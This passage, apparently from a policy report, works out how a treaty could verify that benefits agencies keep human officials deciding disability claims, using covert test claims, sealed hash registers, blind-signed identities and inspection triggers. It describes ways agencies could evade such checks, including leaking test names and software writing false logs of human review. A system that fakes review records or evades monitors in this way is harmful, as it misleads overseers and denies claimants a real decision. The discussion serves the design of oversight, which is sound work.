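All four cases checked something a tester could see in the result, such as a request for documents, a returned letter, a delivery time or the name of a drug. It didn't matter whether a person or a program had produced it. The shell-company test worked well because the FATF's rule requires a step the customer can see. A rule that only requires an official to decide doesn't create such a step. If the invented agreement also required the official to ask the claimant about any contradiction in the file before refusing, a single probe could show whether an agency had skipped this step, though software could be made to ask the question too.

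## What would treaty parties have to permit?

Requiring officials to ask claimants about contradictions would make test claims more informative, but the inspectorate would still need another country's consent to send them to its agency. That consent must be detailed enough to cover false names, invented illnesses and the working time of officials who don't know they are taking part.

### Does a test claim from abroad need consent?

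In August 1926, the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight people from the Turkish ship died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested its officer of the watch, and a court sentenced him to eighty days in prison. France argued that Turkey had no right to try him, and the two countries took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, a forerunner of the International Court of Justice. The court ruled for Turkey in 1927.

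Under the judgment, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty allows it, but it may pass laws about events abroad and apply them at home. A parliament could therefore forbid its own hospitals from sharing records with a foreign agency that lets software refuse claims, but it couldn't send inspectors to the agency.

In an example close to an inspectorate's work, the court said it would "undoubtedly" be unlawful for a warship to send an officer aboard a foreign ship on the high seas to investigate a collision or take evidence.

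A test claim sent by email resembles the officer's visit in some ways. Public officials send it to collect evidence for enforcing a rule, and another state's staff handle it believing it is real. But nobody crosses a border or compels an answer, and any member of the public could fill in the same form. The judges of 1927 had no reason to consider such a case. An openly signed question to a foreign agency seems harmless, but an official inquiry in the name of someone who doesn't exist is much harder to defend without the foreign state's consent.

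Spies also collect information abroad under false names, and no general treaty bans or permits this in peacetime. States let their own services do it but punish foreign spies for it. A government can keep a spy's findings secret and deny knowing the spy, but an inspectorate has to show its evidence to the state it accuses.

The *Lotus* rule binds states, so it doesn't cover university teams like the one that emailed company-formation firms in about 180 countries. Those teams may still break the host country's criminal law. If a ministry instructs a team to send such emails, though, international law generally treats sending them as the state's own act.

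A treaty would settle this by granting the permission the court said was missing. The parties would have to agree on exactly what to permit.

### Who sends the claims?

Each party could test the others' agencies, or a joint secretariat could test them all. Suppose a treaty has twenty parties and each may send 120 claims a year to each foreign agency. One agency could then get 2,280 claims a year from the other nineteen parties, which would take its officials 1,520 hours at 40 minutes per claim. A secretariat would need to send the agency only 120.

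Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, weigh the same choice for inspections of AI developers. States may more easily trust a third party to act in good faith, but it takes longer to set up and lacks the intelligence services of a major power. One compromise is a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries. Baker and colleagues also warn that authorizing an international agency to spy would expose states to new risks. Security ministries would probably raise the same objection to a secretariat that sends requests in the names of invented citizens. The treaty could address this by limiting the secretariat to forms and addresses open to the public.

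States might prefer to test their own agencies and report the results, which would avoid the *Lotus* problem, but governments have little reason to look hard for their own breaches. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspection bodies would likely need to be international, to avoid both lax self-policing and overreach by foreign authorities. It proposes that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, approve search warrants. Such a judge could also approve the secretariat's annual plan of test claims, so the host would consent only once, to the judge's appointment, and would never see the plan.

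### Immunity for the people who send them

Submitting a false disability claim can be a crime, so the treaty has to give immunity to the secretariat's staff and to any doctor who signs an invented medical letter. Prosecutors would worry that a tester might keep the money or that a fraudster might pose as a tester. The immunity should therefore cover only claims that the secretariat registered before sending, and it should end if anyone keeps a payment.

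Each party would have to permit these tests in its own law. The Australian Government (1994) did something similar for chemical weapons, with an act that provides for challenge inspections by international inspectors and makes it an offense to interfere with monitoring equipment.

Some existing laws would hinder covert tests. When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asks to visit a site in the United States, *22 USC 8122* requires the government to notify the owner in writing as soon as possible, stating the visit's purpose and the basis for choosing that site. Related provisions in *TITLE 22* generally require the owner's consent or a judge's warrant. A covert test claim would be useless if the tested agency got such a notice first, so legislators would have to allow notice after the test.

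### Identities that the host can't recognize

A benefits agency checks names against a population register, a tax record or a bank. An invented claimant can pass only if the host state helps to create her identity, but a state that knows her name can warn the agency. Asking for more identities than the secretariat needs doesn't solve this, because all of them are fake and the agency could have officials handle every claim made under them.

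How serious this is depends on who is hiding the breach. If an agency has quietly automated its refusals to save money, its government may want to find out, in which case it will keep the names secret. If the government itself approved the automation, it has a strong reason to leak them.

| Source of identities | What the host government learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A small office in the host country creates them and faces criminal penalties for disclosure | Every name, if it overrules the office | Fails against a government that wants to cheat |
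| The host signs identity certificates without seeing the names on them | How many there are | Fails if the agency looks up each claimant in a central register |
| A hospital or charity that often submits claims vouches for the claimant | Nothing, if the hospital keeps the secret | Works only where agencies accept such vouching |
| Volunteers with real disabilities file truthful claims | Nothing | The secretariat can't add invented details or repeat one claim many times |

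The second option uses a blind signature, a cryptographic technique that works like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The signature goes through to the certificate inside, which the signer never reads. Anyone can later confirm that the signature is genuine, but the signer can't tell when it signed that particular certificate. This option suits countries where people prove their identity with a digital certificate, but many agencies also want an address history or a tax record, which a signature can't supply.

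No single option works against every kind of host, so the secretariat should probably combine the first and the last. That would also let it detect a leak. Suppose that software decides half of an agency's claims, and that for claims like that of the woman who spent the whole month in hospital, where a truthful answer on the form is misleading, it refuses 80% while officials refuse 10%. Twenty volunteers with such claims would get about nine refusals. If the government had given the agency the names of 60 invented claimants with similar stories, officials would decide all 60 and refuse about six. The gap between 45% and 10% is about three and a half times its standard error, so the secretariat would have good reason to suspect a leak. The nine refused volunteers would need help with their appeals.

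### A register that nobody can read until the end

The secretariat must be able to prove later that a claim was a test, without telling anyone at the time. It can do this with a sealed register. Before sending each test claim, it puts the full text, the date and a long random number through a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short code, and deposits only the code with a neutral body. Nobody can work back from the code to the text, and changing a single letter produces a completely different code. At the end of the year, the secretariat publishes the texts, dates and random numbers so that anyone can recalculate the codes and check that they match.

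The random number is essential because without it, an agency that got hold of the codes could calculate the code for every claim it received and look for matches. The secretariat should also deposit some dummy codes so that the length of the list doesn't reveal the number of tests.

The secretariat must open the whole register, including the tests that the agency passed. Otherwise it could send 300 claims to an honest agency whose officials overlook a letter 10% of the time, and publish only the 30 or so failures. An agency's lawyers would rightly insist on this rule.

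### Quotas, exclusions and withdrawals

Finance ministries will want a limit on how much work the tests cause. New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, is a precedent from arms control, as it provided for 18 on-site inspections a year (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*). For test claims, a limit on officials' hours would be fairer than a limit on the number of claims, since some claims take much longer than others. A limit of 80 hours per agency would allow 120 claims of 40 minutes each. If the probes had a sensitivity of 0.8 and none of the claims produced a hit, the secretariat could rule out only automation rates above about 3%. States that want strict enforcement would therefore object to the limit.

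Some bodies should get no test requests. An invented emergency call could delay an ambulance. A fictitious lawsuit takes up a judge's time, and courts have to be independent of the governments that sign treaties. A military command might mistake a strange message sent under a false name for an attack. Yet people may care most about human judgment in these same bodies. Wasil and colleagues mention that states might ban AI in nuclear systems, and test requests could not check compliance with such a ban.

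A government could also use exclusions to avoid testing, for example by moving its benefits agency into the defense ministry on paper. To discourage this, the treaty could set each state's list of excluded bodies when it joins and delay any changes until the following year.

Withdrawing test claims promptly limits the harm they do, but if every test claimant withdraws a day after getting the money, the agency will soon learn to recognize them. The treasury could stop the payments without telling the agency why, although this gives one more office a list of names it might leak.

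### Personal data and retaliation

The replies contain officials' names, and the secretariat may store the replies in another country. Data-protection authorities and staff unions will want strict limits. The secretariat could replace the names with codes, then delete the key that links codes to names once any dispute is over. The treaty should also forbid using the results to discipline individual officials, or officials will have good reason to try to detect the tests.

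People who reveal a breach need protection too. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers it studied suffered retaliation, and only 13% had sought anonymity. The sample is not random, since it includes only cases that became known, but the rates are high enough to justify a ban on retaliation that protects volunteers and identity office staff as well as whistleblowers.

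The treaty also needs a rule against trying to identify the tests. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that many arms-control agreements forbid the parties to interfere with each other's means of verification. Such a rule is awkward to apply to a benefits agency, which has to look for false claims anyway. The treaty could instead let the agency investigate a claim for fraud but forbid moving it from software to an official because the claim might be a test.

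### What should follow a hit?

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers one model. Any member can request a surprise inspection, called a challenge inspection, of any site in another member's territory. The other member can't refuse, and the convention's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours. Under rules called managed access, the inspected state may protect unrelated secrets by removing sensitive papers, covering equipment and logging off computers. A treaty that allowed inspections of automated decisions would have to drop the right to log off computers, since the computers hold most of the evidence.

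No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, although members accused one another of violations. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have requested one in 2018 instead of launching airstrikes. According to UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, the convention's organization has instead dealt with shortcomings through means ranging from informal clarification to technical assistance. States may be reluctant to accuse each other formally, so an inspection that depends on an accusation may never happen. A treaty on automated decisions would work better if the records opened automatically once test results passed an agreed threshold.

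The second model is the IAEA's Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives nuclear inspectors wider rights than ordinary safeguards do. Inspectors can visit a site to resolve questions or inconsistencies in what a state has declared. The IAEA usually gives at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours for places on a site it is already inspecting. It may give even less notice in exceptional circumstances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. Ordinary safeguards also allow some routine inspections with no notice. During Additional Protocol visits, inspectors may examine records, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021) explains. But the protocol forbids the agency to check a state's declarations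 "mechanistically or systematically", according to PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, a training page from a US national laboratory.

A hit resembles the inconsistency that lets the IAEA ask for a visit. The tested agency's records might explain it, for example by showing how long an official had the file open and what the software had proposed. A hit alone is weak evidence, since officials overlook letters and may use software to draft replies. States would also more readily accept a request for records than a verdict based on a trick.

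Using invented claimants makes privacy less of an obstacle. Inspectors can read the agency's full files on these claimants without intruding on anyone, because the files contain no real person's medical history. They would need access to real people's claims only if the test files pointed to a breach.

There are also good arguments against treating a hit only as a reason to inspect records. The agency keeps those records and could alter a log within minutes, so even two hours' notice may be too long. Agencies could partly address this by depositing a hash of each day's logs with a neutral body, which would expose later changes. This wouldn't help if the software wrote false logs from the start, for example by recording half an hour of reading for every claim when no one had read any of them.

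The opposite worry is that a single hit could give the secretariat access to records too easily. If officials trigger a probe by accident 10% of the time, ten probes will produce at least one hit at 65% of innocent agencies, and thirty probes at 96%. A secretariat that could demand records after one hit could therefore inspect almost any agency, and a hostile state might try to use this to obtain a rival's files. With the earlier threshold of four hits out of ten, the secretariat could inspect only 1.3% of innocent agencies.

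Some test results are so strong that the agency should have to explain them. The treaty could list a few, such as a reasoned refusal issued within seconds of receiving a long claim, and treat them as breaches unless the agency's records prove otherwise. An agency that won't open its records should be found in breach. Baker and colleagues note that a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation.

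When findings on AI development are ambiguous, Baker and colleagues also suggest a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, then more intrusive checks and, in extreme cases, switching off the computers while the investigation continues. For a benefits agency, the focused investigation should probably come first, because a request for clarification would give the agency a chance to alter its logs. The equivalent of switching off the computers would be to suspend automated refusals until inspectors have finished.

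### Agencies that don't answer strangers

Giving each country the same quota of tests would not ensure equal scrutiny. One country's agency may accept claims through an online form and answer questions by email, while another's requires claimants to appear in person with an identity card. The secretariat could send 300 claims to the first but might manage only 20 visits to the second. If neither set of tests produced a hit, the secretariat could rule out automation of more than about 1.25% of claims at the first agency, but only of more than about 17% at the second.

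The first country could fairly complain that its openness had led to more inspections. Its government might close the online form to avoid them, which would hurt claimants who can't easily travel. The second country could reply that the treaty changed little for the first, since foreigners and researchers could already write to that country's agency. It could add that admitting actors to its own offices would be a real concession.

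The treaty could set a level of automation, say 5%, that every state's checks must be able to rule out, instead of setting equal quotas. A state whose agencies are hard to test from outside would compensate by opening a random sample of records each year without waiting for a hit. States with closed agencies would probably resist this, but without a rule like it, the states that are easiest to test would have a good reason not to sign.

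### What proposals for AI agreements cover

Two detailed proposals for verifying AI agreements don't include test requests among their main methods. Wasil and colleagues examine ten methods for detecting forbidden training of AI models or forbidden data centers, including satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data and inspections of data centers. They leave detecting forbidden uses to future work, and suggest special licenses built into hardware as one possibility.

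Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, which rely on features of AI chips, devices attached to the chips, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. They also consider testing AI products from outside through public websites, but say this would miss uses that aren't public and wouldn't reveal how a company trained its model. A dishonest operator might also recognize the tests from their wording or internet address, though this may be difficult.

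Their scope also explains why they focus on other methods. They deal mainly with activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and a benefits agency needs far less computing power. If it received 30,000 claims a month of 20,000 words each, its software would have to process about 230 words a second. One server could do that, and power meters and satellites would not detect it.

Other work focuses on access. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections of data centers can often substitute for technical methods that don't exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic or surprise inspections as feasible now but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts the policies in eight proposals into three sub-problems. Krawec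 (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines the International Atomic Energy Agency's tools one at a time.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explores five families of possible agreements. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal scheme would show one party that another is following the rules while protecting the most important secrets of both. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) also stresses tools that don't require states or companies to expose their secrets. Test requests meet this standard well, at least until a positive result opens the organization's records to inspection, because the tester sees only what any applicant would see.

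Most of this work is about how much computing a state uses and what it trains. A delegation limit concerns who made a decision, and an automated decision that breaks the limit can take very little computing power. The proposals give test requests little or no role, which is therefore weak evidence against such requests, but it also means that none of these researchers has worked out the terms for using them.

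### A year under such terms

Suppose the invented agreement now has these terms, and in January the secretariat picks a benefits agency at random. Software decides half of the agency's claims, and an official approves each automated refusal with a click. Nothing in the agency's published figures looks suspicious, since its twelve officials would themselves have time to decide the 2,500 claims it refuses each month.

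The judge approves a plan for 120 claims, which uses up the agency's quota of 80 hours. The host's identity office creates the claimants, and the secretariat deposits the codes in the register. Sixty claims contain the wrongly ticked box and the consultant's letter that contradicts it. The other 60 are similar but have no mistake. Every agency in the treaty receives yearly compensation, $4,000 in this case, whether or not the secretariat tests it.

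From February to June, 24 claims arrive each month. When an official writes back with a question, secretariat staff answer as the claimant. When an official books a medical examination, the secretariat cancels it the same day so that a real claimant can have the appointment. The treasury quietly stops payment on the claims that the agency grants.

By July, the agency has refused 27 of the 60 claims with the mistake and 3 of the 60 without it. In trials elsewhere, officials overlooked the letter about 10% of the time, so the secretariat expected six refusals among the 60 claims with the mistake. The treaty opens the records at 15 such refusals, a number that honest officials would reach in fewer than one in a thousand such tests if their mistakes are independent.

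Inspectors give 24 hours' notice and read only the 120 test files. In 24 of the 27 refusals, an official approved the software's proposal within ten seconds. In the other three, an official had the file open for about half an hour but overlooked the letter. Those three refusals were honest mistakes, but the secretariat couldn't have known that from the letters.

In August, the host government argues that an official who clicks "approve" has made a decision. The states had foreseen this argument and required officials to read each claim they refuse, so spending ten seconds on a claim is not enough.

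In September, the inspectors look at 200 ordinary refusals chosen at random. The agency covers the claimants' names and medical details, so the inspectors see only the software's proposals and the times. Officials approved 104 of the refusals (52%) within ten seconds, with a margin of error of about seven points. At that rate, officials approve roughly 1,300 refusals a month within ten seconds.

In October, the parties agree on a remedy. Officials have to decide those refusals again, starting with the ones from January. There are about 11,700 by the end of September, and at 40 minutes each, the work will take four officials a year.

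In December, the secretariat opens the register, and the host government confirms that all 120 claims match their codes. The identity office cancels the invented claimants, and the agency removes them from its statistics. The secretariat deletes the key to the officials' names, and the agency may not discipline any official over the results.

If the government had given the agency the 120 names in January, officials would have decided every test claim themselves, refused about six of the 60 with the mistake, and then gone back to approving the software's proposals. The secretariat would have reported no sign of a breach, unless it had also sent in volunteers whose names the government didn't know.
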